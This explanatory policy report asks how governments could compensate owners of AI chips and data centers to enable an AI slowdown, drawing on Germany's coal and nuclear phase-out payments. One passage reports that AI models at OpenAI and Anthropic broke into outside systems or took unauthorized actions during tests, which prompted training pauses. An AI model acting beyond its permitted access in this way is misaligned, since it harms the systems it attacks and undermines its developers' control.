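# Compensating the owners of AI computing facilities to make a slowdown possible

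## What does it mean to buy out owners before a slowdown?

Developers train advanced AI models on very large numbers of specialized chips, which run for months in data centers. A government could slow that work by limiting the size of training runs, the number of chips in one place or the construction of new facilities. Here, a slowdown means any binding limit on the growth of AI capabilities. A pause is a slowdown that stops frontier training for a stated time. Frontier training means the very large computing runs that produce the most capable new models.

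A slowdown would cost the owners of AI hardware money. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, put the largest American technology companies' spending on computing clusters at about $670 billion in a single year, and much of that hardware would earn less under a slowdown. A buyout pays the owners to close, idle or hand over an asset, or to stop opposing the rule that devalues it. Germany paid the operators of its coal plants in this way. No government has yet bought out the owners of compute, meaning the chips on which AI runs and the facilities that house and power them.

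### How a rule strands an asset

Economists call an asset stranded when it loses most of its value before the end of its useful life because rules, markets or technology have changed. A stranded AI computing facility still works, but it no longer earns an income.

Data centers are badly exposed to this because the owner has already spent most of the money they cost. *Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads* (2026), a paper on the economics of running finished models for customers, estimates that recovering capital accounts for 87% of the cost of that work, assuming that an owner keeps the chips for four years. Capital costs do not fall when the chips are idle, so an owner who switches everything off saves at most the other 13%.

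How much value owners lose depends on what the rule forbids. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, would cap training but preserve access to current AI applications. A data center could then keep serving existing models, and its owner would lose only the difference between what training would have earned and what serving earns. That difference could be large if every training cluster began competing for the same customers at once. New York's recent moratorium on new data centers, which Ashwin Murthy of the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law mentions in Columbia Law School's *Decommissioning Data Centers*, blocks future facilities but leaves existing ones running. It may even raise their value, since nobody can build a competitor nearby. A tax on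 compute could devalue existing hardware without ordering any facility to close, which would make the loss harder to trace and a claim for compensation harder to frame.

### Who the incumbents are

The incumbents are the firms and investors that already own assets a new rule would devalue. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper on what Congress should do if AI investment collapses, describes several kinds of incumbents and the financial ties between them.

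The hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. They have other businesses to fall back on, and together with Oracle they hold more than $350 billion in cash and liquid assets. Smaller cloud firms, or "neoclouds", are much less able to absorb losses. CoreWeave, the best known, had $14 billion of debt and $5 billion of revenue in 2025. AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic buy much of their computing from larger companies, several of which also invest in them. Nvidia, the dominant chip maker, owns shares in many of the firms that buy its hardware. Lenders also have a stake. Neoclouds have borrowed more than $20 billion using their chips as collateral, and Meta financed a $27 billion data center in Louisiana through a separate company, which keeps the debt off Meta's own balance sheet. Pension funds and life insurers supply part of the money for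 such loans.

These ties complicate paying "the owner". Payment for the Louisiana site would go to the separate company, which would pass most of it to its creditors. A lab that rented the capacity would get nothing unless the scheme also covered tenants, even though a ban on frontier training might hurt the lab more than anyone else.

Firms with this much at stake have reason to resist. *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes the US and Chinese governments acting to delay superintelligence until 2040. In an online discussion of the scenario, one commenter said the initial market crash and the resulting industry outcry would be a main political barrier to any such plan. The commenter also expected compensation for dismantled chips and chip factories to be expensive, but gave no figure.

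Companies do not all resist a slowdown equally, though. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and Anthropic for several, after their models broke into outside systems or took other unauthorized actions during tests. Both companies also endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow development. Nolan (2026) adds in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that both were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at trillion-dollar valuations, and that neither wanted to slow so far that customers left for a rival. In June, Anthropic had said that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but warned that if one company stopped alone, the others would race ahead (The Jakarta Post, *Anthropic calls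 for pause of global AI development*, 2026).

A lab in that position may object much more to stopping alone than to stopping along with everyone else. A rule that also binds all its rivals would address that objection without any payment to the lab. The rule would do much less for a neocloud that has loans to repay, because it would still owe interest even if its competitors had stopped too.

### Four measures of loss

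A government that decides to pay owners can draw on four common measures to set the amount. Book value is what the asset cost, less the depreciation charged so far. Forgone profits are the present value of the earnings the owner would have made without the rule. Salvage value is what the asset is still worth after the rule, either in its best permitted use or on resale. The fall in share price measures the loss in value of the whole company rather than the single facility.

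Suppose a facility cost 100 and its owner has charged 60 of depreciation, which leaves a book value of 40. It would have earned a further 60 in present value without the rule, but under the rule it is still worth 25 because some uses remain legal.

| Basis of payment | Calculation | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Book value less salvage value | 40 − 25 | 15 |
| Forgone profits less salvage value | 60 − 25 | 35 |

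Neither sum includes the original 100. The two payments differ by 20, which is the profit the owner expected to make beyond the remaining cost. The hardest part of any negotiation is likely to be deciding whether the public should pay for expected profit.

Accountants already make the first calculation. The International Accounting Standards Board's *International Accounting Standard 36 Impairment of Assets* (2004), which companies in many countries follow, requires a company to compare an asset's carrying amount (its book value) with its recoverable amount. The recoverable amount is the higher of what the company could sell the asset for, after selling costs, and the present value of the cash the asset will bring in if kept. If the carrying amount is higher than the recoverable amount, the company must report the difference as an impairment loss. A company must check for impairment when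 there are warning signs, such as an adverse change in the law or an asset becoming idle. In the example, the owner would report a loss of 15. The other 20 would not appear in the accounts because the owner had never recorded it as an asset.

An outsider can check book value, but it depends on how fast the owner chose to depreciate the chips. After three years, chips that cost 100 have a book value of 25 on a four-year schedule and 50 on a six-year one. Ramzanali notes that some financial experts see a discrepancy in how companies have changed their schedules for AI chips. Forgone profits are even less certain, because they rest on a forecast of a market that the rule has abolished. Salvage value may turn out low because, as Murthy points out, the largest data centers are so specialized that owners would struggle to sell or lease them for other purposes. If the salvage value in the example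 were 5 instead of 25, the two payments would rise to 35 and 55.

A fall in share price reflects losses that no facility-level sum covers, such as customer relationships and projects not yet begun. A survey of US utility law from the American Bar Association similarly distinguishes the cost of stranded assets from the broader loss of "enterprise value", and raises the question of whether regulators will recognize the second at all. Share prices can also mismeasure the loss because they move only on news that investors did not expect. Sen and Schickfus (2017) followed the shares of German power companies through three stages of one climate proposal. The government first proposed an extra charge on carbon emissions that would have stranded plants burning lignite, a soft brown coal. It then replaced the charge with payments to owners for not running the plants, and reports later emerged that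 the payments might break European rules on state aid. Share prices did not change significantly after the first two announcements and fell after the third. Sen and Schickfus infer that investors had known about the risk all along and had expected the state to pay. Measuring the loss by the market's response to the original proposal would therefore have given a figure of about zero.

### Bailouts, subsidies and nationalization

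The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* defines a bailout as support that a government gives to a company or industry to prevent its collapse. A buyout differs from a bailout because the government's own rule, rather than the market, causes the loss.

That distinction is clear in principle but hard to apply when both kinds of loss happen at once. AI stocks lost about $3 trillion in November 2026, and some commentators blamed fear of regulation after the US midterm elections. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, reject that explanation because the shares were already falling before the vote. They also cite an October estimate from the research firm Gartner that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue.

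Suppose the market in the example declines before there is any rule, and the facility's expected earnings drop from 60 to 30. The rule now costs the owner 5. A government that bases compensation on the old forecast pays 35, of which 30 is a bailout. Using book value gives some protection if the owner writes down the asset promptly. If the owner has marked it down from 40 to 30, the payment is also 5, but an owner who delayed the write-down would still claim 15.

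Construction subsidies have the opposite effect of a buyout because they add capacity. About forty US states offer them for data centers, according to Ramzanali, and in Missouri a project that invests $25 million and creates ten jobs can be exempt from all state and local sales taxes. The AI Now Institute counts federal tax credits and a $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear plant for Microsoft's data centers as the beginning of a bailout, but they are subsidies under the definitions used here. Subsidies are relevant to the price of a buyout because a state that helped pay for a facility and later pays its full book value has paid for part of it twice.

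Nationalization means that the state takes ownership of an asset, and it may well keep the asset running. Ramzanali wants public bodies to buy data centers cheaply after a crash and turn them into a public cloud. Murthy suggests that states could seize abandoned ones and run AI on them. Neither plan would cause a slowdown. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, mentions a reported proposal for a much smaller public holding, in which the US government would take 5% of OpenAI, and warns that such stakes could turn into a "backdoor bailout". A buyout overlaps with nationalization when the state buys a facility in order to shut it down. The state then pays 40 or 60, because the owner also gives up the permitted uses, but it gets an asset worth 25, so its net cost is the same as before.

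### When to pay, and for how long

A government can promise payment in advance, by writing a formula into law before the rule takes effect, or it can announce the rule and bargain afterwards. Bargaining leaves the sum open until the facts are in, but the owners know their own costs and the officials mostly do not. One way around this is a reverse auction, in which owners bid the payment they would accept to close and the lowest bids win. An advance promise gives both sides certainty. It could also tempt firms to build more than they otherwise would, a problem economists call moral hazard, so a law might set a cut-off date after which new investment earns no right to compensation. The German share prices suggest that the two options are not fully separate, because investors there behaved as though they held a promise before the government had made one. *Climate Policy, Stranded Assets, and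 Investors’ Expectations*, a summary of the same research, advises governments to commit to a clear path, to fixed payments or to both.

Owners can also close an asset permanently or idle it. For AI hardware, idling may be only slightly cheaper for the government, even though it pays for only some lost years and the owner keeps the facility. Chips lose value to newer models whether or not anyone uses them, so two idle years out of a four-year life take away at least half of what the owner bought. Someone must also look after the site. Murthy describes earlier generations of abandoned data centers that stood vacant for long periods with a skeleton crew of guards and maintenance staff.

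Idled capacity can also be restarted. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a lab that pauses while the world's compute keeps growing. When the lab resumes, it has more compute than when it stopped, and it passes the later milestones faster than if it had run at full speed without a break. In the model, an early pause can even lower total risk because the lab spends less time at each dangerous stage, but this result depends on risk rising no more than in proportion to speed. The paper also cites a warning from the AI Futures Project that if countries agree to leave chips idle and the deal later lapses, AI capabilities could jump ahead very quickly. Closing facilities permanently and destroying the chips removes that stockpile, along with most of the salvage value.

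### Three claims for paying

People who favor buyouts usually make one or more of three claims, which later sections test in turn.

One reason to pay the owners is that they are owed the money. They invested lawfully, often with official encouragement, and the public now wants to change the terms for its own benefit. On this view, it is unfair, and perhaps illegal, to make the owners bear the whole cost. How much they are owed depends on what the law or fairness protects, which might be the 15 of unrecovered cost or the full 35.

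Another argument is that paying owners is efficient, because a government that must cover an owner's loss has to consider whether the slowdown is worth that much. Suppose an owner would lose 35 by closing a facility. If closing it prevents harm worth 50, the state can pay the owner 35 and the public still comes out ahead. If it prevents harm worth only 20, the payment would exceed the benefit, which is a reason to leave the facility open. A reverse auction could also identify the owners who would lose least by closing.

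The third claim is that payment wins owners' political consent. An owner who stands to lose 35 has reason to spend heavily on lobbyists and lawsuits, but has less reason to do so if paid 35 in compensation. An offer of 15 would still leave the owner 20 short, with a reason to oppose the slowdown. On this view, the right sum is whatever ends the opposition, which need not match any of the four measures.

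## What did Germany pay to close its coal plants, and was it too much?

In August 2020 Germany passed a law to end coal power by 2038, with plant owners paid in two ways. Operators of hard coal plants bid for payment in reverse auctions. The two big lignite operators, which also mine the fuel, negotiated lump sums with the government: €2.6 billion for RWE in the Rhineland and up to €1.75 billion for LEAG in eastern Germany. Per unit of capacity, the lignite deals were worth about seven times the average winning bid in the first auction.

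Germany gave two reasons for keeping the large lignite plants out of the auctions, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024). First, lignite contains so little energy for its weight that transporting it far is uneconomical, so each plant depends on a nearby mine, and closing either one changes the plans for the other. Second, RWE and LEAG controlled 90% of lignite capacity, which left too few bidders for a competitive auction. Rival energy companies objected that the large plants could have bid alongside the small lignite plants that did take part, but the Commission sided with Germany.

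### The hard-coal auctions

In each auction round, the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, announced how much capacity it wanted to retire. Owners bid a price per megawatt, and the state paid each winner the amount it had bid. The law capped bids at €165,000 per megawatt in the first round and lowered the cap later. Under the law, the state would eventually order the remaining plants to close without compensation, so an owner who held out for a better price risked getting nothing.

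German officials divided each bid by the plant's past yearly carbon dioxide emissions per megawatt, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of first tendering process to reduce the production of electricity* (2020). Bids with the lowest price per tonne ranked first. Suppose one plant emitted 5,000 tonnes a year per megawatt and its owner bid €100,000, while another emitted 2,000 tonnes and its owner bid €60,000. The first bid works out at €20 per tonne and the second at €30, so the first plant wins despite its higher price. The rule favored plants that ran for many hours a year.

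Four of the seven rounds show how prices moved as competition faded.

| Results announced | Capacity sought | Capacity accepted | Winning bids per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 (first round) | 4,000 MW | 4,788 MW | €6,047 to €150,000, average €66,259 |
| April 2021 (second) | 1,500 MW | 1,514 MW | all well below the legal cap |
| July 2021 (third) | 2,481 MW | 2,133 MW | €0 to €155,000, average €102,799 |
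| August 2023 (last) | 542 MW | about 280 MW | €45,000 to €85,200 |

In the first two tender rounds, owners offered to close more coal capacity than the state wanted to buy out. The first round cost about €317 million. Competition kept prices low in the second round as well, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of second coal phase-out tendering process* (2021).

The Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021) lists eleven bids, which together fell short of the capacity put out to tender, so all of them won. The average price rose by 55%, and the round cost about €219 million. One winner bid zero, perhaps because the owner meant to close the plant anyway. For the first time, the highest bid also won. An owner who expects every bid to succeed has little reason to bid below the price cap. The Bundesnetzagentur still expected to meet its target for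 2022, partly because owners were closing plants or converting them to other fuels outside the scheme.

The last round drew bids for only about half the capacity on offer. The Bundesnetzagentur's president announced in *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023) that the oldest remaining plants would now be ordered to close, with no payment to their owners. Clean Energy Wire, a news service on German energy policy, reports that all seven rounds covered about 10.7 gigawatts (GW), or 10,700 MW. If the average price across all seven fell between the averages of the first and third rounds, the whole program cost roughly €0.7 billion to €1.1 billion.

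The most surprising winner was Moorburg, a nearly new plant in Hamburg that belonged to the Swedish company Vattenfall. Enerdata's *Germany awards 4.8 GW of contracts for early coal-fired plant closure* lists both of Moorburg's 800 MW units among the first-round winners. Modern units at Moorburg and another plant, Westfalen, made up 2.4 GW, half of the capacity accepted (S&P Global, 2020). Even at the highest winning bid, Vattenfall would have received only €240 million for Moorburg.

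For that decision, Vattenfall had to compare the payment with the plant's future profits, which looked poor. The cost of building the plant was irrelevant. Hanns Koenig of the consultancy Aurora Energy Research, quoted by RenewEconomy, thought the EU's climate plans might have been the deciding factor, because even newer coal plants could quickly lose value as renewable power grew. The owner of an expensive new data center could also accept a low price for it after losing confidence in the market for AI.

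### The first case for RWE's €2.6 billion

Under the lignite contract of 2021, the government promised each operator a total sum rather than an amount for each plant. It would pay the money in 15 yearly instalments, and the operators had to spend it on restoring their mines. In return, RWE and LEAG gave up the right to challenge the closures in German courts or before international arbitration tribunals. They also let the government bring closures planned for the 2030s forward by three years without paying more.

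Germany could not pay any of the money until the European Commission approved it as state aid, which is public support that gives a company an advantage over its rivals. The Commission opened an in-depth inquiry on March 2, 2021, and set out Germany's case and its own doubts in *State Aid SA.53625 (2020/N)* (2021).

Germany's consultants simulated the European electricity market up to 2040 to get a power price for every hour. They then estimated when each lignite plant would have run at those prices and how much it would have earned. They added up the profits the plants would lose by closing early and discounted them by 7.5% a year, since money that arrives later is worth less today. RWE's forgone profits came to €1.525 billion. The compensation, discounted in the same way, was worth €1.337 billion, so Germany concluded that RWE would not receive too much.

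That result depended on profits decades in the future. RWE's plants would have had to run until 2051 to earn as much as the compensation, and in the model, the last ones ran until 2061. Excluding the four units due to close after 2030 reduced the forgone profits to €640 million, less than half the value of the payment.

The Commission doubted that the plants would have lasted as long as Germany assumed. Germany assumed that RWE's units would run for 48 to 70 years, but a separate study it had commissioned on the cost of restoring the mines assumed 40 to 55. Germany counted 14 more years of profit for one unit, Niederaußem D, which closed at the end of 2020, but could not confirm that the unit met the pollution standards due to take effect in August 2021.

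The carbon prices were also out of date. Power companies in the EU must hold a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Germany took its long-term permit prices from a 2018 International Energy Agency forecast, which assumed $25 per tonne in 2025 and $43 in 2040. Permits already averaged €25 in 2020 and would average €81 in 2022. Germany had also supplied detailed figures for only two plants, and had not shown how different prices would change its result.

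### New arithmetic for the same sum

In October 2022, during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, RWE agreed with the government to close its three newest units in March 2030 instead of at the end of 2038, and to run two older units for another 15 months to save gas. The total compensation stayed at €2.6 billion, but RWE would receive the last instalment in 2029 rather than 2034.

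That December, Germany sent the European Commission a new calculation. It covered only the nine units that had already closed or would close by March 2025, and it counted no profits after 2026. The consultants used futures prices from the German energy exchange instead of a long-range forecast. A futures contract fixes a price now for power or permits delivered later, and lignite operators commonly use such contracts to lock in their profit up to three years ahead. For units that had already closed, the consultants averaged prices over the two weeks before closure. For the rest, they used the average over two weeks in autumn 2022.

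The Commission found that the first calculation had included only the variable costs of mining, which made lignite look more profitable than it was. The new one also included the fixed costs. The consultants left out the income from selling heat, and they lowered their assumed power prices by 1.7% to 3.2% because keeping the plants running would have added to supply.

RWE's forgone profits came to €2.2 billion, more than the payment, which is now worth €1.7 billion. The European Commission rejected the profits claimed for 2026 as too far in the future, but the remaining profits still came to €2.0 billion. It approved the payment on December 11, 2023. Margrethe Vestager, who was in charge of EU competition policy, said the investigation had confirmed that the sum complied with state aid rules, according to EU Reporter's *Commission approves €2.6 billion state aid to RWE for early closure*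 (2023).

The second method was much sounder than the first. But it could not show that €2.6 billion was a reasonable price when the two sides agreed to it, because power had since become far more valuable. A rough calculation of the change, based on figures in the two decisions, assumes a plant that turns 40% of the energy in its fuel into electricity and so emits about one tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour.

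| Euros per megawatt-hour | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wholesale power price | 30.5 | 96.8 | 235.4 |
| Carbon permits | 25 | 53 | 81 |
| Mining the lignite | 15.5 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Left before the plant's own fixed costs | −10 | 28 | 139 |

Actual earnings swung less than this because operators sell much of their power in advance. About three-quarters of the mining cost is fixed, so a plant could just about cover its variable costs even in 2020. Still, an official valuing lignite plants would have found little profit to replace at 2020 prices and a great deal at late-2022 prices.

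Germany had therefore justified the same payment first with lost profits up to 2051 and then with lost profits up to 2026. The lost profit counted for Niederaußem D fell from 14 years' worth to none. The final calculation also left out RWE's three newest units, which had the most working life left. Eight local energy companies complained that Germany was using wartime prices to defend a promise it had made under completely different conditions. The Commission replied that it was reasonable to use the profits RWE could expect to lose at the time each unit closed.

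### What RWE could have won in court

The European Commission also concluded that Germany would have owed the owners nothing if it had simply ordered the plants to close. As the Commission reads German constitutional law, the state may restrict how owners use their property if it has a good public reason, and it must pay only if an owner bears an exceptional burden that longer notice or other transitional help cannot relieve.

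RWE would have fully depreciated 14 of its 16 units by the time they closed. The other two opened in 2012 and would still have had a combined book value of about €570 million in 2030. But RWE had more than seven years' notice of that date, and the Commission thought RWE should have known when the units opened that climate policy might force them to close early. If a German court did award compensation, the Commission expected it to cover those two units at most and to be less than €2.6 billion. It rejected a comparison with Germany's nuclear operators, to whom an earlier law had promised a fixed amount of output.

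This did not make the payment illegal. EU rules allow a government to compensate the owner of a profitable coal plant for forgone profits even if national law does not require it. The payment only had to stay below the forgone profits, and the Commission found that it did.

### LEAG has to prove part of its loss

LEAG's plants will close between 2028 and 2038, too far ahead to determine from futures prices what they would have earned. Germany first estimated LEAG's forgone profits at €1.291 billion, compared with a payment worth €565 million. But Germany had assumed that LEAG would expand its mining into two areas for which it did not yet have permits. The European Commission noted that under the plans of the previous owner, Vattenfall, forgone profits would be €371 million, less than the payment.

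EU rules normally require a government to update its calculation when a plant will close more than three years after the award. LEAG opposed this, arguing that a contract should settle such risks for good. The environmental law group ClientEarth wanted each instalment to be based on the profits the plants would actually have made.

The final deal is a compromise with two parts. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG* describes one part that covers fixed extra costs, including help for employees, and another that depends on a formula for forgone profits. Particle.news' *EU Clears Up to €1.75 Billion in German Aid to Leag* puts the fixed part at about €1.2 billion, for restoring the mines and for agreed social costs. LEAG can receive up to €550 million more, but only if it turns out that its plants would still have been profitable after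 their legal closing dates.

The German parliament approved the necessary changes to the contract on November 6, 2025, and the Commission announced its approval on November 18, according to Energie-Chronik's *Agreement on ending lignite-fired power generation can finally come into force* (2025). Clean Energy Wire's *EU clears €1.75 billion in compensation for early coal plant closures* reported that the Commission found no overcompensation.

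The formula protects taxpayers against paying for profits that never existed, but it applies to less than a third of the money. The fixed €1.2 billion is harder to explain. In 2020, consultants working for Germany estimated that early closure would add only €14 million to €35 million to LEAG's mining and financing costs in Lusatia, its main mining region. LEAG claimed about €2 billion in damage besides lost profits, including the cost of staff changes, lower lignite output and lost sales of coal briquettes. Social costs and later estimates of the mining costs would have to account for nearly all of the fixed payment.

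### The charge of overpayment

Greenpeace's estimate was the lowest. According to the European Commission's summary of its complaint, Greenpeace objected to three assumptions behind the original payments. It called the assumed power and carbon prices arbitrary, since lignite had been growing less profitable for years. It also argued that Germany had ignored the fixed costs that owners save by closing, which are almost all of a plant's fixed costs and about a fifth of a mine's. Correcting for this alone would have more than halved the compensation. Finally, it objected that Germany had counted four or five years of lost profit per plant, while the Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, recommended no more than three. With all three changes, compensation fell from a combined €4.4 billion to at most €154 million for RWE and €189 million for LEAG.

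Other critics focused on the cost of carbon permits. The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups, calculated that permits would cost RWE about €19.5 billion by 2039, which would make any profit impossible. The campaign network CAN argued that permit prices at the time of the inquiry would leave almost half of Germany's lignite capacity losing cash. Permit prices kept rising, as these groups had expected, but they had not foreseen that power prices would rise much faster.

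Estimates of RWE's loss differ widely. The company claimed €8.7 billion, made up of €5.5 billion in lost profit and €3.2 billion in extra costs. It argued that its lignite plants were cheap to keep running because it had already paid for the mines and power stations, so they would have been among the last to leave the market.

| Estimate of RWE's loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Greenpeace: lost profits after three corrections | at most €154 million |
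| Book value of the two newest units in 2030 | about €570 million |
| Germany's first calculation: units closing by 2030 | €640 million |
| Germany's first calculation: all units | €1.5 billion |
| Germany's second calculation: profits up to 2026 | €2.2 billion |
| RWE: lost profits | €5.5 billion |
| RWE: lost profits and extra costs | €8.7 billion |

The government added that a negotiated deal spared the state years of lawsuits and gave everyone a reliable timetable, benefits that such estimates leave out. Critics feared that owners would keep failing plants open just to collect the money. According to the European Commission, Germany answered that the law set only the latest closing dates and that an operator would receive the same amount if it closed a plant sooner.

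Whether RWE received too much depends largely on its mines. Germany's consultants estimated in 2020 that early closure would add between €1.9 billion and €2.3 billion to the cost of restoring them. Most of this came from a decision to preserve the Hambach forest beside one of the mines, which meant moving large amounts of soil and managing the groundwater. If these costs count, RWE lost much more than it was paid, even on the lowest of Germany's own profit estimates. RWE's accounts for 2019 also suggest this. The company set aside another €2.0 billion for its mines, partly because of interest effects, and wrote down its lignite plants and mines by €527 million.

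The consultants had to rely on public information, though, and admitted that the operators knew more. Environmental groups objected that mining companies should pay to repair the land they dig up. Germany replied that it was covering only the extra cost of stopping early. The Commission never decided how large that cost was, because profits at 2022 prices were enough to justify the payment. Germany probably promised RWE more than the company could have expected in 2020 to lose on the power plants alone, but it may not have promised more than the expected losses on the plants and mines together.

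### Paying plants to stand by

Germany had already paid the owners of eight lignite units, with a combined capacity of 2.7 GW, to take them off the market. Under that scheme, which the European Commission approved in 2016, the units stayed available as a reserve for four years before shutting down for good. Sen and Schickfus studied how this plan affected share prices. The owners received €1.6 billion, or about €600 million per gigawatt. The later deals with RWE and LEAG averaged €483 million per gigawatt, according to figures from Germany in the Commission's 2021 decision.

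Keeping plants in reserve for four years before closing them therefore cost about a quarter more than closing them outright. Germany attributed the difference to the requirement that reserve plants remain available. ClientEarth suspected that the owners were paid more than this justified, because the formula did not deduct staff costs from the revenue it replaced.

The 2020 law kept a smaller version of the reserve for three units, which will spend one to four years in it. Grid operators may call on them only after all other measures have failed. Two of the three may shut down after 18 months and still receive the full payment, so the state is paying them largely to leave the market rather than to provide backup. ClientEarth called the reserve payments double compensation because the owners were also being paid to close. The European Commission eventually disagreed because the two payments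 cover different years.

A government that paid owners to keep their AI chips idle probably would not also have to pay for keeping the chips ready to restart at short notice, since nobody would need that. But if the pause ended in permanent closure, the government might have to pay the owners again.

### What the prices reveal about an owner's loss

The auctions did not measure an owner's full loss, because every bidder knew that an order to close might follow. Suppose a plant would earn €10 million a year for 15 years, but its owner expects to have to close it without payment in five. Ignoring discounting, the law costs the owner €150 million if the plant closes now, but €100 million of that would be lost even without a sale. The owner would therefore accept as little as €50 million to close now. It will bid close to that if it has plenty of rivals and ask for more if it has few. At a bid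 of €50 million, the other €100 million goes uncompensated. Low bids at Germany's auctions may therefore reflect the threat of unpaid closure as much as the value of the plants.

Negotiation reveals less, because each side has a reason to exaggerate. RWE accepted 30% of what it said it would lose, so either it had overstated the loss or it did not expect to do well in court. Better evidence came in October 2022, when RWE agreed to give up almost nine years of production from 3 GW of its newest capacity with no increase in compensation. Germany's first calculation had valued just three extra years of lost profit from RWE's late-closing units at €365 million.

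In exchange, RWE could run the two older units for an extra 15 months and would receive its compensation sooner. If the units ran four-fifths of the time, those months would have brought in about €300 million at the 2021 margin in the table above, and more at the 2022 margin. Even so, RWE seems to have placed a modest value on its coal profits in the 2030s, which Germany had treated as a large part of the company's loss.

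LEAG's formula comes closest to measuring the loss because it uses later electricity and carbon permit prices to calculate whether the closed plants would have been profitable. This works because those prices are public. A similar formula for AI would need a market price for computing capacity, and the slowdown itself would change that price. An auction might attract plenty of bids from smaller cloud companies, but a handful of hyperscalers own much of the capacity, and they could hold out for a high price much as the lignite operators did.

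## What did the Vattenfall dispute establish about a duty to pay?

The European Commission thought Germany could have closed its lignite plants without paying the owners. For the nuclear plants, however, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2016 that two kinds of loss required compensation, though it upheld the country's exit from nuclear power. The Swedish company Vattenfall had meanwhile taken Germany to an international tribunal over the exit, claiming about €4.7 billion. Germany ended both disputes in 2021 by agreeing to pay four companies a total of €2.43 billion.

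### Three laws in nine years

Germany first legislated to end nuclear power in 2002, after reaching an agreement with the power companies. The law gave each reactor a fixed allowance of electricity it could still produce, based on an operating life of 32 years, rather than a closing date. A plant had to close once its allowance ran out, but companies could transfer allowances from older plants to newer ones. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016), the allowances totaled 2,623 terawatt-hours, or about 262 years of output from a single plant.

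RWE also received an allowance for Mülheim-Kärlich, a reactor that had already shut down for good, which let it run other reactors for longer. In return, RWE dropped a lawsuit against the state of Rhineland-Palatinate and withdrew its application for a license to run Mülheim-Kärlich. This was a buyout in which the compensation was extra operating time rather than money.

A new government wanted to keep nuclear power as a bridge to renewable energy. On October 28, 2010, parliament voted to add 1,804 TWh to the allowances, enough to run each plant for another 12 years on average. Less than five months later, a tsunami caused the meltdowns at Fukushima. On March 16, 2011, the environment ministry announced a moratorium. A new law that took effect on August 6 canceled the extra allowances, closed eight reactors immediately and set closing dates for the others, the last of them in 2022. The 2002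 allowances remained valid, but a company whose reactors had to close early could no longer use all of them. The power companies put their total damages at about €19 billion, according to DW's *German utilities win nuclear dispute*.

### Why the phase-out was lawful

E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall complained to the Constitutional Court that the 2011 law violated their property rights. The Swedish state owns Vattenfall, and German courts do not normally let state-owned companies invoke such rights. The court made an exception because Vattenfall would otherwise have had no way to challenge the law in Germany.

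The companies argued that Germany had expropriated them, which would have given them an automatic right to compensation. The court disagreed, holding that under the German constitution the state expropriates property only if it acquires the property for itself or for someone else. A rule that restricts what owners may do is not expropriation, even if it destroys almost all of the property's value. Nobody had acquired the reactors, so the court asked whether the law placed an unreasonable burden on their owners. Compensation was one way to make such a burden reasonable, but the court expected it to be the exception.

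The purpose of the law easily passed this test. Parliament wanted to end a small risk of enormous harm as soon as possible. The companies objected that Fukushima had revealed nothing new about German reactors, which the same parliament had considered safe enough a few months earlier. The court accepted that there were no new findings but held that parliament did not need any, because how much risk to accept from a dangerous technology is largely a political decision, and lawmakers may change their minds when the public does. It added that a shift in public opinion alone will often not justify a sudden change that devalues protected investments, but in this case there were also weighty reasons of health and safety.

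A government that restricted frontier training could make a similar argument. Experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, but the harm could be extremely large. Under the German reasoning, lawmakers could act on that risk without first proving that it had grown.

The court also let parliament cancel the 2010 extension without paying for it, even though the extension was almost twice as large as the remaining 2002 allowances. The companies had done nothing to earn the extra output, which parliament had granted for reasons of energy policy, and they had too little time to reorganize their businesses around it. At the price per megawatt-hour that Germany later paid for other allowances, compensation for the canceled extension would have cost about €60 billion, ignoring discounting.

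### The two losses Germany had to make good

Some owners had spent money on their plants after the 2010 vote because they expected to run them for another 12 years. RWE, for example, argued that it would otherwise have closed its Biblis A reactor by mid-2011 without refitting it. The court held that owners had no right to the extension itself but did have a right to some compensation for money they had spent in reliance on it.

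The court strictly defined the period as running from the parliamentary vote on October 28, 2010, to the moratorium on March 16, 2011. The governing parties had announced the extension in their coalition agreement a year before the vote, and the bill had been before parliament since September. But the court held that investors act at their own risk until parliament votes, so neither the announcement nor the bill counted.

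The other loss was much larger. Vattenfall could no longer use about 46 TWh of its 2002 allowances in its own plants, about two-thirds of what it had left at the end of 2010. RWE could not use between 36 and 42 TWh, about a fifth of what it had left. The court found this unreasonable partly because Parliament had granted the allowances as a form of compensation, so that owners could recover their investment and make an adequate profit before closing. Parliament could not withdraw that promise merely because its view of the risk had changed.

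The companies' rivals also fared much better. E.ON could use all its 2002 allowances and still had spare capacity for another 35 TWh, while EnBW had spare capacity for at least 9 TWh. Krümmel, which Vattenfall and E.ON owned jointly, had to close after 27 years, although the government had meant to preserve a standard life of 32. The court found that neither safety nor the security of the power supply justified treating Krümmel differently. Parliament could have avoided the problem by closing the plants in a different order, without delaying the final exit.

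RWE's shortfall came mainly from its Mülheim-Kärlich nuclear plant. The state had settled a lawsuit by promising RWE future electricity output, then made part of that output impossible. Similarly, if a government compensated AI companies with permits for later training runs and a later government withdrew them, the state might owe the companies money after all.

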